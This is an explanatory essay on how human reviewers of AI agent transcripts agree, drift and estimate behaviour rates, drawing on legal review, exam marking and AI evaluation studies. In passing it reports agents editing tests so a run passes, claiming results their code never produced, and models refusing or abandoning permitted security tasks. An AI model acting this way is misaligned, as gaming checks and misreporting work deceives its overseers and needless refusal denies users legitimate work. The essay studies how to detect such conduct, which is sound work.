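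*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two reviewers) of 0.398 among four experts who judged whether agents working together had properly grounded the information they exchanged. An agent might fail by stating a count it hadn't confirmed, for instance. That kappa is about half of MAST's 0.88, but the studies used different labels and different runs, so the gap doesn't show which annotators were better. The lower score does suggest that expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement on a subtle label.

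### Lawyers who reviewed the same documents twice

The most detailed evidence on repeated review comes from law. In American lawsuits and government investigations, lawyers read large collections of documents and mark the ones relevant to a request. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) studied a review that 225 lawyers carried out when the telephone company Verizon bought its competitor MCI. About two years later, two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers, reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original labels.

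The original lawyers had marked 9.8% of the sample as relevant. Team A marked 24.2% and Team B 28.8%. The two new teams agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents, with a kappa of 0.24. Positive agreement, calculated from their published counts, was 44%.

Those counts also show how much of the disagreement could come from differences in strictness. Team B marked 229 more documents as relevant than Team A did. If the teams had ranked the documents identically and differed only in strictness, they would have disagreed on those 229. They disagreed on 1,487, so most of their disagreement was about which documents were relevant. By contrast, Team A and the original lawyers disagreed on 1,221 documents, and Team A marked 721 more as relevant than the lawyers did, so a difference in strictness could explain more than half of that disagreement.

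Roitblat and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement into random ones, such as fatigue and distraction, and systematic ones, such as a deliberate choice to be inclusive. They cite advisers to a US government programme for testing document searches, who say that lawyers define relevance differently for different opponents, and even at different times in the same case. In that programme, new reviewers marked as relevant only 58% of the documents that earlier reviewers had considered relevant. The consultants Barnett and Godjevac also found low agreement when they compared seven groups of legal reviewers. Pairs of groups agreed more than all seven did together, as one would expect, but no pair was clearly better than the others.

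These figures probably understate how much reviewers would agree on transcripts, because "relevant to an investigation" is a much vaguer label than "edited a test file". They are a better guide to labels such as "misled the user", which are also broad and need interpretation. However, documents are often shorter than transcripts, which should have made these reviewers less likely to miss the important passage.

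### Calibration, double labelling and adjudication

In a calibration round, reviewers label the same small batch separately, compare their answers, and rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement. They then label a new batch, since agreement on the old one would only show that they remember the discussion. Calibration is the best remedy for a vague definition. Maya and Tom could replace "improper changes to tests" with "any change to an expected value that the user didn't ask for", and add a note on what to do when the test itself looks wrong. Calibration can also narrow differences in strictness, but it won't help Tom notice a line he scrolled past.

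Small random batches can leave reviewers with no practice on some rare labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained 81% of the labels on average, missing about five. Sycophancy and misreading a tool's output were among the slowest to appear. A calibration batch should therefore include suspected cases of every label. The resulting kappa will apply only to that batch, and the table above shows how far it could fall in ordinary transcripts.

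When criteria drift, reviewers have to revisit earlier transcripts. If a label's definition changes after 200 transcripts, labels from before and after the change don't mean the same thing, and a rate that mixes them is hard to interpret. The reviewers can relabel the first 200, which takes a lot of work, or search them for only the cases the change affects. If they record the codebook version with each label, they can at least tell which transcripts need another look.

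Double labelling means that two people label each transcript independently. A quicker version has a second person check only the transcripts that the first one flagged. This can catch false alarms but not cases that the first person missed. If Tom had read only Maya's 20 flags, he would not have seen the ten other transcripts that he flagged. A team that can't label everything twice should double-label a random sample of the unflagged transcripts as well as the flagged ones.

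It also has to decide how to combine the labels. If the two reviewers from the prevalence table label 1,000 transcripts with ten real cases, counting a transcript when either reviewer flags it finds 9.6 of the ten on average, with 39 false alarms. Counting it only when both flag it finds 6.4, with fewer than one false alarm. Actual results will be worse if some cases are hard for everyone, because the reviewers will then miss the same ones.

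In adjudication, a third person decides the disputed cases. In this example the reviewers disagree on about 42 transcripts, which take 29 hours to read at 10,000 words each. The double labelling took 1,400 hours, so the extra reading adds about 2% to that time. A perfect adjudicator would end up with the same 9.6 cases and almost no false alarms.

In the Verizon study, Oot himself, a senior company lawyer, decided the 1,487 disputes without knowing the original labels. He sided with Team A 796 times and Team B 691 times, so neither team was reliably better. He judged only 375 of the disputed documents relevant. After his decisions, raw agreement with the original review was 79.8%, up from 75.6% for Team A and 72.0% for Team B.

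Much of that gain, though, came from marking fewer documents as relevant. Of the 488 documents that the original lawyers had considered relevant, Team A found 238, Team B found 263 and the adjudicated set contained only 216. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose only from 0.16 and 0.15 for the two teams to 0.20 after adjudication. These results show that an adjudicator adds another opinion about what counts as relevant. They don't show that Oot chose badly, because the original review may have been wrong about many of those documents.

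An adjudicator who sees only disputes can't correct cases that both reviewers got wrong. Including some transcripts on which the reviewers agreed, without marking them, makes it possible to estimate how common those errors are. The adjudicator also shouldn't know who gave which label, especially if one reviewer is senior to the other.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Some researchers object to trying to settle on one label. Shankar and colleagues question whether a "ground truth" set of labels exists. They compare graders with judges in court, who keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. On this view, disagreement between careful reviewers is information about the transcript that a consensus label discards.

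Suppose ten reviewers split six to four on the converter run but all agree about an agent that deleted every test. A majority vote gives both runs the same label. The team deciding whether the agent may work unsupervised would benefit from knowing about the split, because it suggests that the instructions don't tell the agent what to do when a test looks wrong, a gap the team can fix.

The objection should apply most to judgements about an agent's process, meaning how it behaved along the way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that its automated checker consistently agreed with people less about process than about outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective. This evidence is only suggestive, since the checker may simply have been worse at judging process.

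But a disagreement caused by skimming offers no insight into the case and shouldn't be kept as a second perspective. A team can distinguish it from a disagreement caused by ambiguity with little extra work. Reviewers first label the transcript independently, and the team calculates agreement from those labels. They then show each other the passages they relied on and label the transcript again. If Tom changes his label as soon as he sees the edit, he had missed it. If he still disagrees after they have compared definitions and checked the rounding rule, the case is probably ambiguous, and the record should keep both labels and the reasons for them.

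The team may still need a single label to calculate a rate. It can adopt a rule for choosing one, such as counting every unrequested change to a test, as long as it presents the rule as its own choice. It can also report how much the rate depends on that choice. Maya and Tom each put the rate of the behaviour at 2%, but it is 1% if the team counts only the flags they share and 3% if it counts every flag.

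## How a change of reviewer can look like a change in the agent

Rates that depend on whose flags count are especially a problem when a team reviews the same agent every month. The team wants to know whether its last update helped, but it may also have changed reviewers.

Suppose Maya scores a support agent's conversations from 0 to 10 in March, and her average is 8.0. In June Tom joins her, and each scores a random half of the conversations. Tom gives each conversation one point less than Maya would.

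| | Agent's level on Maya's scale | Tom's share | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8.0 | 0% | 8.0 |
| June, if the agent hasn't changed | 8.0 | 50% | 7.5 |
| June, if the agent has improved | 8.5 | 50% | 8.0 |

If a new reviewer scores half a point lower than the previous one, the average drops by half a point even when the agent hasn't changed. If the agent has improved by half a point, the average stays the same, and the team may decide that its update was useless.

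The model behind this example is

score = agent's state + reviewer's severity + noise

The agent's state is how well it works in that period. Severity is 0 for Maya and −1 for Tom, and noise covers whatever is peculiar to one conversation, such as a confused customer. A batch is a set of runs from the same period. Between two batches,

change in average = change in state + sum of (change in each reviewer's share × severity) + change in noise

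Tom's share rises from 0 to 50%, which contributes 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. Reading more transcripts reduces the noise but not the half-point drop from Tom's scoring, so a large sample can make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

### How shared batches separate the reviewer from the agent

If Tom had replaced Maya, nobody could have distinguished his strictness from a decline in the agent. But each of them scored a random half of the June conversations, so the agent was the same for both, and the one-point gap between their averages has to come from the reviewers. Maya also scored the March batch, so her March and June averages show how the agent changed.

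Not every pair of reviewers has to share a batch. If Tom later shares a batch with a third reviewer, Lena, the team can put Lena's scores on Maya's scale by comparing both with Tom's. This fails only if a batch has no reviewer in common with the rest.

Sharing a batch takes no extra reading time, because no conversation has to be read twice. But it depends on assigning conversations to reviewers at random. If Tom gets the angriest customers because he is good with them, the model will count their difficulty as his severity.

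The comparison can't show whether Maya or Tom is right, because severity is always relative to a reference point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, measured each model's severity against human scores and then against the models' own average, and found the same gaps between the models both times.

### An interviewing agent that seemed to stand still

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, applied this model to Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Their form grouped its items into nine families: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (delays in responding), speech pacing, coherence, audio-visual sync, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome.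 The main index averages the nine family scores. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session.

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored only 47 recordings, all from one batch.

On interview recordings from the same batches, reviewer B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. Batch, which reflects when an interview took place, explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

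The raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is effectively zero. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers' severity, it rose by 0.102 a month. The arithmetic is the same as for Maya and Tom. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but reviewer B went from scoring none of the batch to scoring 43% of it, which lowered the raw average by 0.34 (43% of 0.79). The raw average therefore rose by only 0.13, with the 0.01 discrepancy due to rounding.

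Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, and her scores rose by 0.124 a month. Her trend is a useful check because it needs no correction for differences between reviewers.

### Why a single correction doesn't work

Reviewer B wasn't stricter about everything, so adding 0.79 to all his scores wouldn't correct for the change of reviewer. He flagged critical failures in 2.0% of his recordings, compared with 5.0% for reviewer A. Part of that difference arose because only reviewer A scored the spring batches, when failures were more common, but he still flagged 2.2 percentage points fewer in the batches they shared. His arrival therefore hid an improvement in the index and exaggerated one in critical failures. The raw critical-failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month. The adjusted rate fell by 0.78, which isn't clearly different from no change.

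His severity also varied between the nine families. He scored 1.40 standard deviations below reviewer A on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two roughly agreed on freezes, audio-visual sync and interruptions. If the firm had added 0.79 to all his family scores, his latency scores would still have been 0.61 too low and his structure scores 0.66 too high. Its engineers might then have worked on pauses that bothered only one reviewer.

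Zhang and Esposito's explanation is that reviewers disagree on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but agree on events, such as whether the video froze. If this carries over to transcripts, Maya and Tom should differ little on "edited a test file" and much more on "explained the change clearly". A team would then need a separate severity estimate for each label.

A fixed correction is a poor fit for rare flags. Reviewer B flagged fewer critical failures than reviewer A in each of their first five shared batches, by as much as 7.2 points, but in the last four they differed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Their standards may have converged, or there may have been fewer failures left to disagree about. Either way, adding 2.2 points to reviewer B's rate is too much by August, and could make the estimated failure rate for the 10 August batch about a point too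 high.

One solution is to measure severity in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. A severity of 0.7 then roughly halves the odds whatever the prevalence, so it turns a rate of 6% into 3% and a rate of 2% into 1%. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a model of this kind, the many-facet Rasch model, for ratings of hateful comments:

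log-odds of the next higher rating = comment's hatefulness − item's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that rating

The model can also include an extra term for each pairing of rater and item, to account for raters who are strict on one item and lenient on another. Some of the raters were language models, whose severity differed systematically from that of the human raters, so Zhang and Esposito want each new version of an automated judge treated as a new reviewer.

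### How far to trust the interview result

The gap between reviewers A and B on the index ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 over the nine batches they shared. The same reviewer was stricter every time and the gap shows no trend, but it varied more than chance would produce, so his severity wasn't quite constant. Zhang and Esposito consider the adjustment good enough for tracking changes over months but too rough for judging any single batch.

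The adjustment can't detect a change of standard that both reviewers share, and such a change could explain the largest jump in the adjusted index. The index rose by 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update and just after reviewer B arrived. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of the update, an unrecorded change to the system or a different mix of candidates. The two reviewers may also have talked about the form and both become more lenient. The gap between them was similar in those two batches (0.66 and 0.53), so they would have had to move by about the same amount. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the study assumes a stable standard and can't test that assumption.

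Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without reviews or updates, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around its biggest update. The 95% interval is very wide, from one week to 21. The estimate also depends on the jump in late May. When they allowed for it as a one-off change, the estimated drift in the index between updates fell to zero.

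A further assumption is that both reviewers received equally difficult recordings. If reviewer B had been getting the harder interviews since May, he would look stricter than he was, and reviewer A's scores would have risen because her interviews had become easier. Their near agreement on freezes and audio-visual sync counts against this, since bad connections should have lowered his scores on those measures too.

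Support tickets offer some reassurance, because the reviewers had nothing to do with them. From May to September, the number of tickets about interviews grew, but more slowly than the number of interviews, and the ratio of interview tickets to tickets about technical issues fell by about 10% a month. The mix of candidates also changed, however. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for jobs posted in August, and people who arrive by other routes may be more or less inclined to complain.

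One of the two researchers works for the firm they studied. micro1's page for *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), another paper by the pair, lists Esposito as the firm's chief economist and Zhang as affiliated with Harvard University. *Mark Esposito*, a contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, confirms his post. The pair also wrote *No Last Mile* (2026) with micro1's founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (2026), its sales director, Rita Kaur, promotes a managed evaluation service and says serious evaluation requires controlling "reviewer drift".

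So micro1 benefits if its agent looks better and if customers worry about their reviewers. But Zhang and Esposito don't claim that evaluation caused the improvement, the claim that would help micro1 most. They say they can't show this because all of the agent's work was evaluated.

The working paper is preliminary and covers one agent at one firm, and its severity estimates come almost entirely from two people. The reviewers also watched recordings. A text transcript wouldn't show a frozen picture, and it would show a pause only if it included timestamps, so we can't use the 0.79 figure to estimate how much transcript reviewers differ. But the effect of a new reviewer on the average is arithmetic, so it applies to any kind of scoring.

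### When one reviewer's standard drifts

Even if Maya scores every batch herself, her standard may change between March and August. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished this kind of change between sessions from drift within a session, which belongs with the effects of fatigue. Most of the evidence on changes between sessions comes from exam marking, where the same people mark year after year.

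*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency weren't stable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict one year's marking from the last. Records of past marking also became less useful as markers joined and left.

Corrections for severity therefore go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested them on the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. Severity estimates that were applied for several months could become much less useful, and sometimes made the scores worse. A team that measured Tom's severity in June shouldn't still be adding a point to his scores in December.

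Drift can also have a direction. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated essay markers' severity over five successive periods and found that it moved towards the group's average. If Tom's severity does the same, the old correction for it will make the agent look better than it is.

The effect is sometimes too small to matter. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes drift that changed students' final scores by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. This is a scoring company's account of its own study, but the result is plausible because a large exam can average over many questions and markers. Two people reading an agent's transcripts have far fewer judgments to average, so drift may affect their results more.

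*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a statistical model that lets a rater's severity vary over time, instead of making the usual assumption that it stays constant. But if all the reviewers become stricter or more lenient together and score only new transcripts, no model can separate that shift from a change in the agent.

### Scoring old transcripts again

A team can check whether its reviewers' scoring has changed by mixing some of the March transcripts, unmarked, into the August batch. Those transcripts are the same as before, so if the reviewers score them 0.3 points higher on average than in March, about 0.3 points of any rise in the agent's average score since then comes from the reviewers.

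Thirty transcripts are enough for a rough check. If a reviewer's two scores for the same transcript differ with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the average shift over 30 transcripts has a standard error of 0.16. That is small enough to detect a drift of half a point, but not a tenth of a point. Each reviewer would need 21 hours to reread the 30 transcripts if they are 10,000 words each. Reviewers may also recognise an old transcript and repeat the score they remember, which would hide some of the drift.

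Comparing reviewers takes much more reading when flags are rare. Suppose Maya flags 3% of transcripts and Tom flags 1%, and each reads a different random half of a batch. They would each have to read about 760 transcripts, which takes more than 500 hours, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. It is quicker to have both label the same small set of transcripts that includes many suspected cases. But they may not be as strict in ordinary work as they are on that set, because people become more reluctant to flag when cases are rare.

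## Why reading produces observations more readily than rates

Two reviewers who flag 3% and 1% of transcripts have both at least counted, which many reviewers never do. A reviewer might read 30 of 400 coding runs, write down whatever strikes her, and report that the agent "often" edits tests. Her observation may be very useful to the team, but nobody can tell whether "often" means 2% of runs or 20%.

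### What a rate needs

A rate is one count divided by another, so the reviewer first has to define what she is counting. "Edits tests" could mean any change to a test file, or only a change that makes a failing test pass.

To estimate a rate, the reader also needs to choose a unit to count. Dubois and colleagues point out that a signal can belong to a single message, a whole transcript or a set of transcripts, and the choice can change the rate a lot. If an agent refuses in 760 messages of one 800-message run and never in nine runs of 100 messages each, it has refused in 10% of its runs and 45% of its messages.

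It is easy to mix up units when counting problems. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many problems an automated check missed in an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring patterns. In another, it caught none of 23 separate defects and flagged none of 100 conversations. They chose not to combine these results into one figure because patterns, defects and conversations are different units.

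The reviewer must also know how each transcript got into her sample, since a rate among complaints or failed runs isn't a rate among all runs. Finally, she needs to know how often her labels are wrong. In the ordering study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations with the same codebook. One found defects in 15 conversations (19%) and the other in nine (11%). Both found defects in the same eight conversations. They disagreed on another eight, and in seven of those one annotator had missed a real defect.

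### Why open-ended reading finds things anyway

Open-ended reading usually meets none of these conditions. By the time a reviewer decides that edited tests matter, she may have read a dozen runs without checking for them. Her notes mix units, because "keeps apologising" describes messages and "gave up" describes a run. She picks the next transcript because the last one made her curious. She seldom records that a transcript was fine, and nobody relabels her notes to see what she missed.

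The same habits make a reader good at discovery. Following a hunch is a quick way to find out whether something odd happened once or keeps happening, and a reader without a checklist can compare things nobody told her to compare. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, explains that an agent may claim a result that its own code doesn't produce, or describe a method that it never ran. Neither problem is visible in the finished report, so somebody has to compare the report with the code and the logs.

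Many observations aren't confirmed when someone checks them. In a third batch of ordering conversations, the review raised 147 suspected issues. A verification step designed to refute each one confirmed 85, explicitly rejected 22, and did neither for the other 40. If the team had counted every suspected issue, its total would have been 73% higher than the confirmed one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts

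The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity study, published in October 2025, moved partway from observations to rates. It tested nine models from two developers, anonymised as A and B, on 71 tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string of text called a flag, and could use a command line and a programming tool.

The researchers started by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 refused outright. A1, B2 and B3 made an initial attempt and then gave up, sometimes announcing that the task was impossible or asking the user for help. A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating itself. A1 also wrote in strangely emotional language (one of its resignation messages begins "My dearest friend"), which a checklist written in advance would probably not have included.

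They then measured every transcript's length and found the 800-message transcripts full of repeated refusals, which made up about 30% of B4's transcripts. B4 mostly entered its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Keyword searches also found a stock refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's.

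The 30% figure for B4 is close to a proper rate. The unit is the transcript, and the length count covered all 710, so there was no sampling error. B4 may also have refused in some shorter transcripts, which is why the researchers say "at least 30%".

The manual reading couldn't have produced this number, because the sample contained only failures. A run that consists of refusals can't pass, so refusals make up a larger share of failed runs than of all runs. If a model refuses in 30% of its runs and solves 25%, then 40% of its failures are refusals. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. The researchers plotted one attempt by each model at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 barely used its programming tools in seven of them, plausibly because it was refusing. Someone who had read only B4's ten attempts might have put its refusal rate at 70%.

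The study has no comparable rate for giving up. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check individual messages for statements such as a claim that the task can't be solved with the information provided. They checked ten failed runs per model, plus some successful ones for comparison. In the failed runs, B1, B2 and B3 made such statements in 20–60% of their messages. This measures how much of a failed run these models spent giving up, but not how many of their runs ended that way. The researchers spot-checked the labels but didn't measure the error rate.

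The paper acknowledges that its manual review should have followed a tighter protocol, one that recorded whether each feature was present, in how many transcripts it occurred and how common it was within each one. The protocol could also have included a sampling procedure to put statistical bounds on how common each feature was across the full set. The definition of an "issue" was also unsettled. The paper suggests it could mean anything that affects the claims people can make about a model's capability, or a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to get good performance out of the model. Giving up on a task far beyond the agent's ability might count as an issue under the first definition but not the second.

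Even a careful count can be attributed to the wrong agent when somebody summarises it. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short account of the same study, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts while "another" triggered policy warnings in 30%. In the full study, both figures appear to belong to B5. The summary also omits B4's much higher refusal rate.

### Invisible failures in 100,000 conversations

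Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, applied categories from manual reading to a very large set of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Each researcher read 100 transcripts, which helped shape eight categories of failure. In "the confidence trap", for example, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In "the walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they came for and without complaining.

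Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled 100,000 transcripts. It marked 63% as failures and 79% of those as invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of noticing.

The 63% depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In an earlier version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a different sample from the same collection under different rules and found failures in only 18% of conversations. That version also included ratings of overall quality, in which 16% of conversations were "poor" or "critical" and 37% were below "good". The published estimates of how often ChatGPT failed its users therefore range from 16% to 63%, and each is correct by its own criteria.

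The share of failures that are invisible was much steadier, at 78% in the earlier version and 79% in the later one. But this share depends heavily on which conversations are sampled. In nearly two thirds of the earlier sample, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the invisible share drops to 50%. That is still a lot of unnoticed failure, but a product team with mostly long conversations shouldn't plan around 79%.

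Potts and Sudhof tested the labels by comparing two models' labels for 10,000 transcripts. Kappa for invisible failure was 0.46 when the models had only the transcript, and 0.70 when they also had tags for specific signals, such as a factual error or a user's correction. If both models received the same tags, some of that improvement comes from the shared input. Agreement between models doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity, because both can make the same mistake. Human labels would help only if the people worked independently, but in the earlier version, the researchers read their 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis.

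The categories have aged better than the rate. Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the original prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The walkaway and the confidence trap remained among the three most common kinds of invisible failure. (Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the newer models and the judge, so the improvement may be exaggerated.)

### From notes to a rate

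To get a rate, a team first has to turn its notes into a codebook. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, describes how its annotators did this. For every failure, they recorded the step number, a short description close to the wording of the transcript, and a reason. They periodically merged similar descriptions into broader categories. Once the categories seemed adequate, they froze the definitions, labelled the remaining runs, and relabelled the earlier ones.

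The question also has to become narrower. Dubois and colleagues narrow "Why did the agent fail on a coding challenge?" to whether the error "command not found" appears.

The draft codebook then needs a pilot, or calibration round. In the AutoResearch study, three experts labelled 50 of the 800 runs and refined the categories until they reached consensus. As with MAST, that consensus doesn't show how well newcomers could apply the categories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies published incidents involving agents, measured agreement after the codebook had settled. Two researchers drafted the categories from 200 incidents and later independently labelled 139, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 for the type of failure. Even accurate labels can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place for each reported incident.

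After the pilot, the team draws a random sample from the runs it wants to make a claim about. It should fix the sample size in advance, since a reviewer who stops as soon as she finds a case will tend to overestimate the rate. Reviewers label each transcript independently and record whether or not the behavior occurred. They should not know what result the team expects.

Kirgis and colleagues advise calculating the rate separately for successful and failed runs before any more elaborate analysis. If an agent cheats in 5% of runs but nearly all of those runs fail anyway, cheating has hardly inflated its score. The converter run would count among the successful runs, because it passed by changing the test.

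Suppose a reviewer flags 13 of 300 random transcripts, or 4.3%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 7.3%, assuming the runs are independent. This interval accounts only for sampling error. It is calculated as if all 13 flags were correct and the other 287 transcripts were clean, so if the reviewer makes mistakes, the true prevalence can easily lie outside it.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

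Some of the transcripts a reviewer flags are real cases that she caught, and the rest are clean ones that she flagged by mistake. If p is the true prevalence, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for p gives the corrected prevalence:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

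Epidemiologists use this formula to correct for errors in disease tests and call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two people who published it in 1978.

If 1,000 transcripts have a true prevalence of 2%, a reviewer with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity catches 14 of the 20 real cases. She also flags 3% of the 980 clean transcripts, or about 29. Her observed rate is 4.3%, more than double the true rate, even though she missed almost a third of the cases. Correcting the unrounded rate of 4.34% for her sensitivity and specificity gives (0.0434 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0134 ÷ 0.67, or 2%.

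This works neatly because the example supplies the exact specificity. A real team has to estimate it. Here is what the formula returns for the same observed rate if the team believes something slightly different:

| Specificity the team assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 95% | −1.0% |
| 96% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 4.8% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity makes the estimated rate too low by three quarters or too high by 70%. Sensitivity matters far less: assuming 60% or 80% instead of 70% gives an estimate of 2.4% or 1.7%. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 980 transcripts that are clean, which are 98% of the total, while sensitivity applies only to the other 20.

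Specificity estimates are often based on very few cases known to be negative. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that had checked the test's accuracy included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. This gives an estimated specificity of 96.9% and a corrected prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if that woman had tested negative, and −1% if one more woman without HIV had tested positive.

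Negative results like that are common, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. They also object to treating a test's accuracy as known when somebody had to estimate it from data. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [R(1 − R)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

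R is the observed rate among n transcripts, and p is the corrected prevalence. Se is sensitivity, estimated from m known cases, and Sp is specificity, estimated from r known clean transcripts. Suppose the team in the example checked its reviewer on 50 known cases and 100 clean transcripts. The standard error of its 2% estimate is then 2.7 percentage points, almost all of it from the specificity term. If she read 10,000 ordinary transcripts instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall only to 2.5 points.

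The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With values of 50% and 60%, its denominator is 0.1, so any error in the observed rate becomes ten times as large.

The correction is much more reliable for common behaviours. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. An automated classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 labelled skills, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%. The corrected rate was 26.5%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. The uncertainty from that check adds about 2.5 percentage points to the standard error, which is tolerable for a rate of 26% but would be larger than a rate of 2%.

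The transcripts used to measure a reviewer's errors also need careful selection. Suppose the team in the example takes all 43 flagged transcripts and 43 of the 957 unflagged ones, and has an expert label them. The unflagged half will probably contain no missed cases, because there are only six among the 957. If the team pools the two halves without weighting them, the reviewer seems to have a sensitivity of nearly 100% and a specificity of 59%. To estimate the real values, the team has to count each unflagged transcript about 22 times. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample with the same probability design as the main sample and weighting it in the same way.

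For rare behaviours, it's usually better to remove the false alarms than to estimate how many there are. An expert can reread the 43 flagged transcripts, at 10,000 words each, in about 30 hours. If she correctly confirms 14, the rate of confirmed cases is 1.4%, and dividing by the 70% sensitivity gives an estimated rate of 2%. This calculation doesn't require the specificity, but it still requires an estimate of the sensitivity, for example from planted cases or a second reading of unflagged transcripts.

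*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, used a related approach. According to the paper, the corrected count for the whole set would be meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand, so it applied the formula only to reports that an initial search had picked out. Of those reports, 78% were real cases.

No correction can help when there are no flags. The automated check flagged none of the 100 conversations in the ordering study's batch, so the formula gives zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in those conversations.

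### Manual review can be quantitative

People can still produce numbers by reading, as doctors do when they read scans and historians do when they code archives. The AISI researchers evidently agree, since the sampling procedure they wanted was part of a better protocol for manual review.

Estimating a rate takes much more reading than finding behaviours to worry about. A reviewer can read 30 transcripts of 10,000 words in 21 hours and list the things that seem worrying. Suppose the team then pilots a codebook on 50 transcripts and labels a random 300, with two people reading each one. The reading takes about another 490 hours, not counting time for judging, discussion or adjudication, and produces one rate with an interval several percentage points wide. The team can label a few other behaviours during the same reading, though a longer codebook is harder for reviewers to remember.

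Some behaviours are also hard to define precisely enough to count. "Changed an expected value in a test" is easy to define, but experts will be less consistent in applying "misjudged which approach was worth pursuing", which is at least as important for a research agent. The AutoResearch study treats its findings about that kind of judgement as lower-confidence for this reason. A team that counts only what it can define precisely may get accurate rates only for its less important problems.

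So it makes sense to spend the 21 hours first and measure a rate only if a decision depends on it. Comparing two models usually requires a rate, and so does checking whether an update helped.

### When one case is enough

Many decisions don't depend on a rate. If a grader rejects a correct answer because of rounding, one transcript proves that the task is broken, and the fault will affect every agent that gives the same answer. The team should fix it whether it spoiled three runs or 300, and needs a count only to work out how wrong its published scores were.

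One case also disproves a claim that something never happens. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about safety analyses, which may need only a small number of identified incidents. Suppose one of the 400 coding runs ends with the agent deleting the customer's database. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.006% to 1.4%, so in 10,000 runs a month the team could expect anything from less than one deletion to about 140. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but the team would remove the agent's permission to delete databases whether the true rate was at the low end or the high end.

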